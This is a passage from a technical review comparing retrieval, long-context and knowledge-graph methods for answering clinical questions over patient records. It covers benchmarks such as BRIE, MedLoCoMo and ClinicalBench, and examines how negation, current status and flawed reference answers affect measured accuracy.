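Myers and colleagues set two other tasks, each with 200 stays. One was to list every scan with its date. Scans occur throughout a stay, so the latest notes were nearly useless: GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 18.5 with 8,000 tokens of recent notes, 64.0 with 60 chunks and 66.4 with 128,000 tokens. (These scores allow the date to be off by one day.)

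The other task was to list the diagnoses that needed active care and leave out old or resolved ones, which is close to asking what is true now. The models did slightly better with recent notes than with retrieval, probably because late notes in a hospital stay usually list the problems under treatment. On the team's main measure, o4-mini scored 41.4 with 8,000 tokens of recent notes and 39.8 with 60 retrieved chunks, and the other two models also scored higher with recent notes. But scores hardly varied across the designs, and the team suspects that its scoring method had reached its limit.

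### Records of hundreds of notes

The records in BRIE, the benchmark Cahoon and colleagues built at Stanford, are much longer. Its 68 patients had a median of 400 notes, and one had 9,319. The questions are ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from the older notes and used them to write questions and answers. Physicians reviewed the results, and the team kept 508 questions.

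The team tested nine models with up to five ways of supplying the record. "Recent" filled the prompt with the latest notes, up to the model's limit, and "Recent 180K" stopped at 180,000 tokens. BM25 and dense retrieval each supplied the top 50 chunks, about 50,000 tokens. In the agentic design, the model ran its own keyword searches, opened notes and decided when to stop. The team tried this design only with the two Claude models.

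The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The table shows results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Recent | Recent 180K | BM25 | Dense | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
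| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | – |

Cahoon and colleagues give the overall range as 0.28 to 0.78, but their full results run from 0.43 to 0.80. In either range, even the best combination left out at least a fifth of the facts.

Dense retrieval matched or beat using the recent notes for nearly every model, while using 69% fewer tokens on average. Weak models gained the most. Recall rose by 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but only 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already good at finding facts in a long prompt. BM25 did worse than dense retrieval for all nine models.

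For both Claude models, the agentic design had lower recall than using the recent notes. Opus averaged about four steps per question, out of a limit of 300, so it may often have stopped too soon. Stopping too soon was also the most common error when Kwon and colleagues had models check notes against tables. The agent could search only by keyword, so an agent with dense search might do better.

Every design had lower recall on the 232 questions that combined facts from different encounters than on questions about a single source. The drop was 0.10 for Recent 180K, 0.12 for Recent, 0.13 for dense retrieval, 0.14 for BM25 and 0.20 for the agentic design. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that retrieval made the omissions worse. The agentic design's result supports this, but the drop for dense retrieval was only 0.01 larger than for Recent.

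The designs differed much more clearly when the evidence was old. In 63 questions, at least one necessary fact last appeared more than 180,000 tokens back. Recall on these questions was lower by 0.16 for Recent and 0.25 for Recent 180K, while the other designs showed no significant drop. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because a prompt that stops at 180,000 tokens cannot contain older facts. In one case, GPT-5.4 could not report the original plan for a patient's atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) because the note did not fit in its prompt. Retrieval therefore has an advantage for questions about whether something was ever true or when it began.

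A model can also miss evidence that is in its prompt, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the bone marrow biopsy described earlier, which pointed away from a relapse. In another case, the recent notes led the same model to mix up separate admissions for urinary infections. It missed the culture report, which named the bacterium and the antibiotics that would work against it. Dense retrieval found both the report and the earlier treatment.

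The pancreatitis example comes closest to an error of negation. A patient had upper abdominal discomfort, and the question was about previous pancreatitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, based on the recent notes, listed alcohol-related episodes in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Everything in the answer was true, but the omission could make another attack seem more likely than the full history did.

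In BRIE, the models mainly failed by leaving facts out rather than making them up. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's notes supported 99.2% of the facts that the team extracted from the models' answers. However, this figure is a poor measure of outdated facts, because a fact passed if any note supported it. In the invented chart, for example, "takes metformin" would pass on 3 October because two older lines support it.

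The recall score is also lenient about time. It can treat events within about two weeks of each other as one episode, and a later event involving the same drug does not cancel an earlier one. BRIE has no category for negated findings. Its results are good evidence of how much each design leaves out, but they don't show how often an answer gives the wrong status.

The general pattern seems stable. The team tested Qwen3.5 27B on 1,000 new questions it had generated from admissions in 2026. Recall was slightly lower, and the model had trouble with the same kinds of question. Allowing several reference answers per question raised the scores but did not eliminate omissions.

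### One admission or several

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 questions from MedLoCoMo, the benchmark of invented conversations based on real hospital stays. It compared five kinds of context: the full history, the latest admissions, retrieved passages, short facts that another model had extracted from each admission, and a mixture of passages and facts. All except the full history were limited to 7,000 tokens. The team estimated the average history at 35,000 tokens, although MedLoCoMo's creators put it at about 74,500.

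On answerable questions, the models averaged 63.1% correct with the mixture and 44.8% with the full history. Most of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history; the team counted the rest as errors. Without Mistral, the averages are 61.8% and 57.4%. The next table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the other three models (Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.2 3B).

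| Type of question | Full history | Latest admissions | Passages | Facts | Passages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One admission: reason for a treatment | 72.0 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 62.5 | 82.1 |
| One admission: medical reasoning | 66.9 | 39.9 | 73.2 | 55.9 | 73.7 |
| Several: comparing admissions | 54.5 | 41.0 | 54.8 | 42.4 | 54.8 |
| Several: how often something happened | 43.4 | 35.2 | 44.3 | 34.7 | 47.3 |
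| Several: progression over time | 50.4 | 33.1 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 51.1 |

Models were six to eight points more accurate with retrieved passages than with the full history when the answer lay in one admission. When it lay in several, accuracy differed by no more than about two points, and the full history was slightly ahead on questions about progression. Retrieval still used far less text. AlMannaa and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger set of questions and different models.

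Extracted facts did worse than passages on every type of question. The model that extracted them was told to preserve negation, uncertainty and dates, but it could keep no more than ten facts per admission, so it must often have dropped a fact needed to answer a later question. Adding the facts to the passages usually helped a little.

The latest admissions were a good source only when the evidence was recent. With them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 83.8% when the evidence lay within about two admissions of the end of the history, and 36.1% when it lay more than 20 admissions back. At that distance, the mixture of passages and facts gave 61.1%. No design made the models good at declining unanswerable questions, and averages ranged from 15% to 34%.

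The software had to cut many of the full histories short for Qwen3-8B, which can read only about 32,000 tokens, so a larger window might have improved its results. The conversations are cleaner than real notes. The two models that judged the answers agreed on 79% of them, and no clinician checked their judgments, so differences of one or two points mean little.

### Questions that need several steps

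Comparing two states of a patient takes several steps. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) tested whether accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. The test used 301 questions from MedAlign, which clinicians wrote about Stanford patients. One-step questions ask for a single fact. Three-step questions may involve calculations with dates, and four-step questions draw on at least four parts of the record.

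The lower half of the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's results when Basu gave it four times more of the record or added retrieved passages to the original text. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and text | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
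| Claude, four times more text | 30.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude, with BM25 passages | 29.7 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Claude, with dense passages | 40.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 20.6 |

Basu attributes the decline to the models' failure to combine facts, not to missing text, because four times as much context did not remove it. This evidence is weak, since even the larger prompts probably left out most of the history. The original prompts included only about the first 8,000 characters of each record (at most about 2,000 tokens), and about 95% of the records were longer. The larger prompts had at most about 8,000 tokens, and MedAlign records cover almost 11 years on average.

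Basu checked whether the shortened records contained enough evidence, and reports that 93% to 95% of the questions with two or more steps passed. A question passed if the text contained just one word of four or more letters from the reference answer, excluding very common words. When at least 30% of those words had to appear, only 39% to 52% of the questions passed at each level, and the four-step questions had the lowest pass rate.

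The errors could also come from missing evidence. For Claude, the share of answers that failed by omission rose from 52% on one-step questions to 73% on four-step questions. A model that lacked half the relevant notes would omit facts even if it reasoned perfectly. The retrieval test doesn't settle the cause either, because it added only five passages of 200 characters each.

Extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, did not remove the decline. A prompt that required four explicit reasoning steps reduced invented facts from 9.6% of answers to 0.3%, but raised omissions from 58.8% to 76.1%. For a doctor, an omission may be safer than an invented fact if the answer makes the omission obvious.

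The step count also underestimates the difficulty of questions about current status. Basu's example of a one-step question is "What is the patient's current allergy list?" That takes one step if the record has a single, up-to-date list. If an old list includes penicillin and a later note records that a test ruled out the allergy, the model has to find both and put them in date order.

### Why the studies disagree

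The "whole record" means something different in each study, as does "retrieval".

| Study | Typical record | Longest prompt | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMannaa and colleagues | 9,000 tokens (EHRNoteQA) or 46,000 (EHR-DS-QA) | All notes | 5 to 15 chunks of 512 tokens, or the notes they came from |
| Myers and colleagues | 74,000 to 108,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 20 to 60 chunks of 128 tokens |
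| Cahoon and colleagues | 400 notes | 150,000 to 950,000 tokens, depending on the model | About 50,000 tokens |
| Akinrele and colleagues | 35,000 tokens | About 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, depending on the model | 7,000 tokens |
| Basu | Almost 11 years of notes | About 8,000 tokens | 1,000 characters, added to a shortened record |

Record length explains much of the disagreement. When every note fits in the prompt, as in EHRNoteQA, retrieval can remove distracting text but cannot add evidence, and it risks removing the note that shows a change. When the record is too long for the prompt, the long-context design also leaves out notes, because it keeps only the latest ones. In BRIE, dense retrieval could find passages from years that the recent notes did not cover.

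The amount of retrieved text also matters. BRIE's 50 chunks held about seven times as much text as Akinrele and colleagues' study allowed, which left more room for evidence from several encounters. That may be why dense retrieval lost hardly more than the recent notes did on BRIE's questions about several encounters. None of the studies varied the amount of text widely enough to show when adding more stops helping.

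Weak models are easily distracted by long prompts, so retrieval helps them a lot by removing irrelevant text. The strongest model in BRIE gained almost no recall from it, and newer models that read long prompts better may gain even less. Retrieval would still be cheaper. At the prices Cahoon and colleagues used, one question to Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $5.00 with a full prompt and $0.25 with retrieved passages.

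Whether retrieved passages are enough depends on the question, and a stronger model does not change that. A single passage from any of several old notes can show that the invented patient has taken metformin. To answer whether she takes it now, the model also needs some assurance that no later note records a change, and a list of the most similar passages cannot provide that. A long prompt can, if it includes the latest notes and the model reads them correctly. Models may often misread them. In Stinard's ClinicalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on questions about current state even when it had all the notes.

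## Attaching status labels and dates to what is retrieved

When a search ranks passages by similarity, the model has to work out each condition's status while it answers. Software can instead determine the status beforehand by reading every note once and storing each fact with its assertion status and dates. It then uses the status and dates to decide what to retrieve. For a question about a patient's current drugs, it would return the drugs whose dates show that they are still in use.

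Stinard, an emergency physician, built ClinicalBench to test a system of this kind called EpiKG, and published both in May 2026. EpiKG keeps a knowledge graph for each patient, and every link stores the information that separates "patient has diabetes" from "rule out diabetes". Earlier systems that searched medical knowledge graphs dropped this information. EpiKG also uses intent routing, choosing how to search based on the type of question.

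### How EpiKG stores and searches a record

EpiKG turns a note into evidence for the model in five steps.

1. A program finds the medical terms in the note and matches them to the OMOP vocabulary.
2. The rule-based classifier gives each mention one of ClinicalBench's seven assertion labels, such as present, absent or historical. It adds a confidence between 0 and 1, which is high for phrases such as "no evidence of" (0.85 to 0.98) and lower for phrases such as "possible" (0.35 to 0.75).
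3. The software stores each fact as a link in the graph. The link carries the label, the valid time (with a start and an end, if known), the record time, and a tag of past, current or future that the software takes from the wording.
4. When a question arrives, the software picks a route and selects links.
5. It writes the selected links as text, for example "Absent: pneumonia", and puts them in the prompt with passages from the notes.

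The links originally did not record the experiencer. When Stinard added it, accuracy on family-history questions rose from 63.3% to 73.3% under an earlier scoring method, a gain of three questions out of 30.

There are four routes, each with its own prompt template.

| Route | What the software selects |
|---|---|
| Change | Facts grouped by hospital admission, listed as added, removed or continued |
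| Current state | Links that have a current tag or no end to their valid time, one per item, with "Not Found" for anything missing |
| Historical | Links with a past tag, plus items that appear in an earlier admission but not in the latest, marked as resolved |
| Default | Links within two or three steps of the terms in the question |

In Stinard's example of a question about what has changed, a patient's first admission lists lisinopril and metoprolol, and the second lists metoprolol and atorvastatin. The software reports that atorvastatin is new, lisinopril is no longer listed and metoprolol continues, so the model doesn't have to compare long drug lists itself.

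The default route discards links with a confidence below 0.3 and scores the rest:

score = confidence + 0.2 (if the type of link suits the question) + 0.1 (if the tag is "current")

Stinard set the two bonuses by hand, using 20 trial questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the confidence belongs to the label or to the timing. If it belongs to the label, the formula handles the pneumonia in the invented chart well. Suppose the classifier gives "possible pneumonia" a confidence of 0.5 and "no evidence of pneumonia" 0.95. Both links are current and relevant, so they score 0.80 and 1.25, and the scan's finding ranks first. But the 0.3 cutoff would then discard some conditional and hypothetical facts, because confidence can be as low as 0.20 for conditional labels and 0.25 for hypothetical ones.

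The formula does less well on metformin. If both links have a confidence of 0.9, the copied entry in line 6 scores 1.2 and the note in line 7 that she stopped the drug scores 1.1. The copied entry gets the extra 0.1 because its wording is in the present. The formula does not use the dates on the links.

### A current and a historical question

The current-state and historical routes can be tried on metformin in the invented chart, with both questions asked on 3 October 2025.

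| Line | Tag | Valid time | Current-state route | Historical route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: on metformin | Current | From 4 March 2025 or earlier, no end | Keeps | Drops |
| 6: on metformin | Current | No end | Keeps | Drops |
| 7: metformin stopped | Past | Until 10 September 2025 | Drops | Keeps |

The question "Is she currently taking metformin?" goes to the current-state route because it contains the word "currently". The software keeps lines 1 and 6, merges them into one current fact and drops line 7, the only line with the right answer. The model may still answer correctly, because EpiKG also supplies passages from the notes, and these may include line 7. The model would then have to use the passage instead of the labeled fact.

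The question "Did she take metformin in the past?" works better because the historical route selects line 7, so the model can answer that she took it until 10 September.

To answer the first question correctly, the software would have to add an end date to the links from lines 1 and 6 when it reads line 7. Stinard's published algorithm has no such step. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a system with a similar step. When a new fact arrives, the system uses both similarity of meaning and known clinical relations to find stored facts whose status may have changed, and it records the change.

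*MedCache* (2026) describes a design that stores when each fact happened, when it became available, and the interval during which it was valid. The software reconstructs the patient's state when somebody asks a question. With these times, such a system could in principle work out that the patient was not taking metformin on 12 September and also that her discharge summary listed it.

Heart failure is harder for EpiKG because line 3 has a past tag but no end date. If the software treats a missing end date as "still valid", the current-state route keeps the heart failure. Otherwise it reports "Not Found", which a model could easily turn into "no". Neither result matches the chart, which doesn't establish whether the patient still has heart failure.

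### The argument that missing labels limit accuracy

Stinard also gives a formal argument for storing the labels. Take all the mentions of one condition in a patient's record, and let f be the share with any label other than "present". If software discards the labels, the argument goes, it must treat all the mentions alike. Its best choice is to call them all present, which is the most common label in clinical notes, so it gets every other mention wrong:

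highest possible accuracy = 1 − f

Stinard also expresses the loss as entropy, a measure of how varied the labels are:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of mentions with a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. If half the mentions of pneumonia are "possible" and half "absent", H is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If software treats every mention as present, it loses this distinction and H falls to zero.

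In the graph of the 43 ClinicalBench patients, 618 of 3,943 links (15.7%) had a label other than "present", and 442 of these were "absent". Stinard concludes that a system without labels could not exceed 84.3%. That figure is based on links, but the argument is about mentions. Of the mentions, 11.5% were not "present", which gives a limit of 88.5%.

The formula also fails when "present" is not the most common label. Neither mention of pneumonia in the invented chart is labeled "present", so the formula gives a limit of zero, but a program that labeled both mentions "absent" would be right about one of them. The limit should be the share of the most common label.

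A more serious problem is the premise that software without labels must treat all mentions alike. That is true of a graph that stores only "has condition: pneumonia". But when a system gives the model the original sentence, as ordinary retrieval and full-context prompting do, the model can read the "no" in "No evidence of pneumonia" itself.

ClinicalBench provides some evidence that models can recognize negation without status labels. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.5% on negation questions when given all the notes without labels, and 76.4% when given passages from dense retrieval. These scores overstate its ability, because the benchmark checks answers for words such as "no" and "denies", and the model scored 44.5% without any record. Still, a system that treated every negated condition as present should have done very badly on these questions.

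The argument is therefore a good reason not to reduce notes to bare facts, but it doesn't apply to systems that pass on the text. Labels also introduce errors. In a check of 189 mentions, Stinard agreed with 89.4% of the classifier's labels. The sample deliberately included many of the rarer labels, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 84.3% or 88.5%.

### ClinicalBench and its main result

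ClinicalBench has 400 questions about 43 patients from MIMIC-IV. The questions fall into nine categories, including negation and change between admissions. Stinard chose the patients for convenience, not at random. Thirty-two of them had two hospital admissions and 11 had one, so the test provides little evidence about performance on long histories.

Stinard gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same questions with different evidence:

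* **No record:** the question alone.
* **Ordinary retrieval:** passages from the notes, chosen by TF-IDF or by dense search.
* **All notes:** every document in date order. All of them fitted in the prompt.
* **Graph:** facts from the knowledge graph and passages from the notes, without labels.
* **Graph with labels:** the same, with assertion labels and dates.
* **Routed graph:** the labeled graph with the four routes. In one version, the software chose the route from keywords in the question. In the other, called "perfect routing" here, the benchmark supplied the category of each question.

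The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic keyword check scored as correct. It leaves out TF-IDF, which scored 52.0% overall, about the same as dense search.

| Category | Questions | No record | Dense search | All notes | Graph | Graph with labels | Keyword routing | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | 44.5 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 75.5 | 81.8 |
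| Conditional | 20 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Family history | 30 | 3.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Sequence | 40 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Current state | 50 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 18.0 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| Duration | 30 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
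| Historical | 50 | 6.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Change | 30 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 96.7 |
| All | 400 | 21.8 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 68.5 |

With labels added to the graph, the overall score fell from 50.0% to 46.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. But the labels had large, opposite effects on different types of question. Accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on negation questions, but fell from 42% to 12% on historical questions and from 55% to 10% on sequence questions. Eighty answers changed from wrong to right and 95 from right to wrong, and 73 of those 95 were in the five categories that concern time.

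Stinard's examples suggest how the labels made answers worse. When asked about the order of events, the model listed the types of label instead. On a historical question, it noted a "history of depression" and concluded that the depression was over. On a family-history question, it reported a relative's lymphoma as the patient's. The labels added status information to the prompt, but the model used it even when the question was about something else.

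The version with labels also added the dates and the past, current and future tags, so Stinard can't separate the effect of the assertion labels from that of the information about time.

### How much of the gain comes from routing

Keyword routing raised the score from 46.2% to 60.2%, and perfect routing raised it to 68.5%. Stinard concludes that labels help only when the search also suits the type of question. The results by category don't fit that explanation well.

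The keyword router recognized none of the 50 historical questions, but the score on them rose from 12% to 60%, the same as with perfect routing. The score on sequence questions, which always take the default route, rose from 10% to 55%. These two categories contributed 42 of the net gain of 56 correct answers, and choosing the right route can't explain either increase.

The new prompt templates are a more likely cause. Stinard introduced them at the same time as the routes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The scoring may have added to the effect, because it accepts an answer about sequence only if it contains an ordering word such as "first" or "before", and a suitable template would encourage such words. Testing the new templates with the old search would show how much routing contributes.

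The difference between keyword and perfect routing is also less informative than it looks. Perfect routing produced 33 more correct answers, but 20 of them were to change questions, and Stinard's later review found that every reference answer for those questions was faulty. Another eight came from categories that take the same route in both versions. When Stinard left out the change questions and eight other faulty items, keyword routing scored 62.4% and perfect routing 66.0%.

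Those categories also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. The router's choice did not change how the software searched, yet negation scored 75.5% in one version and 81.8% in the other, while duration scored 70.0% and 63.3%. A gap of six or seven points in one category is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

A hospital can't route questions perfectly, because nobody labels clinicians' questions by category before the software receives them. The keyword router chose correctly for 68% of all questions, but for only 20% of those that needed a special route. Syed and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested date weighting, because their software could extract the period a question was about for only 37.8% of the news questions. A language model could probably classify questions better than a list of keywords, but Stinard did not test one as the router.

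### Labeled facts compared with the full notes

Giving Claude Opus 4.6 all the notes worked nearly as well as keyword routing (59.2% against 60.2%), without labels, a graph or a router. It was the best method for sequence questions (82.5%) and slightly better than either kind of routing for historical ones. The whole test took about 3.5 hours this way, against 22 minutes with the routed graph.

The exception was current state, where the model scored only 18% with all the notes and 70% with perfect routing. Stinard attributes this to the long prompt, which requires the model to work out the status of each fact while answering the question, whereas the graph already provides the status. This is plausible, since the notes contain every outdated statement as well as the newest one.

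Stinard also tested how sensitive this result is by adding all the notes to the routed graph and repeating four of the categories, 240 questions in all. The next table compares the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The totals for all notes and for the routed graph are calculated from Stinard's results by category.

| Category | All notes | Routed graph | Routed graph and all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 85.5 | 81.8 | 92.7 |
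| Current state | 18.0 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Historical | 62.0 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| Duration | 43.3 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| All four | 61.3 | 72.5 | 70.0 |

Adding the notes helped with negation and historical questions but lowered the score on current-state questions from 70% to 24%, even though the model still had the labeled facts. Three other models also did worse on current-state questions when they had the notes as well as the graph. MedGemma 27B fell from 58% to 28%, Qwen3.5 35B from 56% to 38%, and GPT-OSS 20B from 56% to 44%.

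Old text in the notes may override the labels, in which case a system that answers questions about current state should leave most of the record out of the prompt. Alternatively, the scoring may have misjudged answers based on the notes. More than half of the current-state reference answers that Stinard checked were faulty, and the scoring gives credit for words such as "current" and "active", which the routed system tends to repeat. Physicians rated only the answers given with no record and those given with the routed graph, so nobody has established how many of the low-scoring answers were wrong.

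The same table contains better evidence that the graph helps. When the model already had all the notes, adding the routed graph raised the total from 61.3% to 70.0%, and every category improved. The prompts also differed, so the graph may not account for the whole gain.

SliceBench, a smaller test with 144 questions about six patients, added a labeled graph while keeping the documents the same. The graph raised the score by 2.2 points, but the margin of error included zero. The gain was 5.0 points for the two patients with the longest records and 0.6 for the two with the shortest. This is consistent with labels helping most in complicated charts, but two patients per group are too few to show it.

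### What the physicians compared

Two outside physicians rated answers to 50 questions without being told which system had produced them. Stinard counted an answer as correct only if both physicians did. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 12 questions correctly when given no record and 23 when given the routed graph, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5).

The physicians' ratings are the most trustworthy measurement in the study, but the baseline is a model with no record, which can only guess or decline to answer. Almost any search should improve on that. Ordinary dense retrieval raised accuracy from 21.8% to 50.8% by the keyword score. The ratings therefore support giving the model evidence from the record, but they don't show that labels or routing are useful.

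The physicians also disagreed about the size of the gain. One rated 24% of the answers correct without the record and 54% with the routed graph, while the other rated 64% and 66% correct. Stinard made the physicians' joint rating the main result only after the paper's reviewers objected to relying on the author's own judgments.

The comparison with dense retrieval is the relevant one for labels and routing. On 362 questions, EpiKG scored 8.84 points higher than dense retrieval with keyword routing, and 12.43 points higher with perfect routing. The first gain is statistically significant, but it depends on the keyword score, which favors the structured answers EpiKG's templates produce. No physician compared EpiKG's answers with those from dense retrieval.

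The test of other models has the same limit. With perfect routing, all six models scored 20.4 to 43.1 points higher than they had with no record. Their routed scores were close together, from 55.8% for MedGemma 27B to 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The keyword score has a practical ceiling of about 70%, which would push the results together, so Stinard withdrew the explanation that good evidence makes up for a weaker model.

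Stinard is the sole author, built both EpiKG and the test, and produced the first version of the reference answers. Stinard also founded Sulci.ai, a company exploring uses for technology derived from EpiKG, and discloses all of this in the paper. The questions, answers and scoring program are public, so other researchers can check the scores. They can't run EpiKG on their own records, because its code hasn't been released.

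### Using dates to search coded events

Cao, Chen and Guo (2026), in *EHR-RAG*, use dates without assertion labels. Their system searches coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, and a language model uses what it finds to predict an outcome. It treats numbers separately from text. For laboratory results and vital signs, the model picks the ten most relevant measurements, and the software supplies the last five values of each. For everything else, the software ranks chunks of events by a mixture of similarity and time:

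score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × time score

time score = the larger of e^(−days before the prediction / 180) and e^(−days after the first record / 3,650)

The second formula gives extra weight to the earliest and latest parts of the record, because the start of a disease can matter as much as its latest stage. This avoids a weakness of simple recency weighting, which Xiang and colleagues found slightly harmful when a question depended on older evidence.

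With the chosen settings, an older event in a long record can get a higher time score than a more recent one. In a ten-year record, an event on the day of the prediction scores 1, an event from a year earlier scores 0.41, and an event from five years earlier scores 0.61. If a patient took a drug five years ago and stopped it last year, the older entry gets the higher score. That may suit a prediction based on the patient's whole history, but it would be a poor way to find out what is true now.

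Another part of the system, more relevant to negation, searches separately for evidence that an outcome will happen and evidence that it will not, then asks the model to weigh the two. In one example, GPT-5 had to predict whether a 56-year-old woman who had just had surgery for a brain aneurysm would stay in hospital for at least seven days. Ordinary retrieval returned mainly risk factors, and GPT-5 predicted a long stay. The paired searches also returned evidence that she had woken quickly and was stable, and GPT-5 correctly predicted a short stay. She went home the next day. Similarly, searching for evidence of pneumonia and for evidence excluding it could help a system find both the suspected diagnosis and the scan that ruled it out.

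Cao and colleagues tested four prediction tasks on EHRSHOT, a research collection of long coded records. The table shows GPT-5's macro-F1 scores, which average F1 across the possible outcomes, weighting rare and common ones equally.

| Prediction | Latest 1,000 events | Ordinary dense retrieval | EHR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least seven days | 66.5 | 64.8 | 70.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 44.4 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
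| Heart attack | 58.0 | 59.8 | 76.3 |
| Severity of anemia | 28.4 | 20.4 | 44.1 |

EHR-RAG did best on all four, but its use of time explains only part of the gain. When the team removed the special handling of dates and numbers, the scores fell by 1.7 points for length of stay and 4.0 for anemia. Removing the pair of opposite searches lowered them more, by 2.6 and 5.5 points.

The paper also reports gains for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on length of stay. But all 24 of one model's figures match the other's, almost certainly because of a copying error, which leaves only the GPT-5 results to rely on. They show that better retrieval can improve predictions from coded records. No task required the model to determine whether a condition was current, resolved or ruled out, so the results don't show whether the method reduces status errors.

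### Keeping every version of a record

Nakajima (2026), in *MedBeads*, proposes storing each entry in the record as a permanent, dated object called a Bead, which nobody can overwrite. To correct an entry, a clinician adds a new Bead that amends or retracts the old one. Software then works out which version is current. A valid retraction takes priority over everything, and an amendment counts only once an authorized person has confirmed it. If several amendments compete, the software uses the time of recording to choose between them.

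The history and the current state stay separate, so the software can rebuild its lists of active conditions and drugs from the permanent entries at any time, for example after someone fixes a bug. It can also reproduce what a model would have received on an earlier date.

The design would solve the metformin problem only if somebody marked the coded prescription as stopped, which would take the drug off the active list. If the clinic doctor wrote only the sentence in line 7, the prescription would remain active, because nothing would connect the new note with the old entry. A person or program would still have to read the note to find the change.

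MedBeads also limits how far a search follows links between entries, but it reports which entries it left out because of those limits or for lack of space in the prompt. A ranked list of passages does not show what was left out. With MedBeads' report, a model answering a question about current drugs could say that its evidence was incomplete.

Nakajima tested the software on 1,135 synthetic patients, whose records totaled 961,578 Beads. Rebuilding the lists from the stored entries reproduced the counts of active conditions and drugs. The test also exposed a fault that made the software choose different links between entries on different runs. Nakajima corrected the fault without changing the records.

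The synthetic records contained no real chains of corrections, so the rules for choosing the current version ran only in small software tests. The records also lacked the copied text that causes many of the problems in real charts. No language model answered questions from the system, and Nakajima states that the results do not show a reduction in hallucinations.

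## How the errors are counted, and how the counts go wrong

An accuracy score depends on the model, the reference answer that the benchmark treats as correct, and the method for comparing the two answers. Software often produces the reference answer and makes the comparison, and it has the same trouble with negation and time as the systems being tested. The clearest evidence comes from ClinicalBench, because Stinard audited its answers and published the results.

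### Reference answers that misread the record

A language model wrote ClinicalBench's 400 reference answers, using the output of software that extracts and labels conditions in the notes. Stinard corrected 54 of them after a pilot review, and all the published scores use the corrected set. Stinard then checked 120 questions against the discharge summaries, reviewing each question once with the answer Claude Opus 4.6 gave without a record and once with its answer from the routed graph. One repeat brought the total to 241 reviews.

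In 56% of the reviews, Stinard rated the reference answer as less than fully correct. For Claude's answers with the routed graph, the last two columns of the table show the percentage that the benchmark's scoring program marked correct and the percentage that Stinard judged fully correct.

| Category | Reviews | Faulty reference answers | Correct, scoring program | Correct, Stinard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
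| Change | 31 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Historical | 30 | 63.3% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Current state | 30 | 56.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Negation | 10 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sequence | 40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Conditional | 20 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Duration | 20 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Family history | 20 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 241 | 56.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |

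The figure for negation comes from only five questions, so it could easily be far off. The overall rate is more reliable, because two outside physicians who rated a smaller set found faults in 61% to 64% of the reference answers.

Stinard traced the faulty questions to five main causes:

* **Misread status (28 questions):** The software took "history of heart failure" as resolved and "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain edema (swelling).
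* **The opposite of the chart (16):** One reference answer denied swelling that the examination had recorded on both sides of the body.
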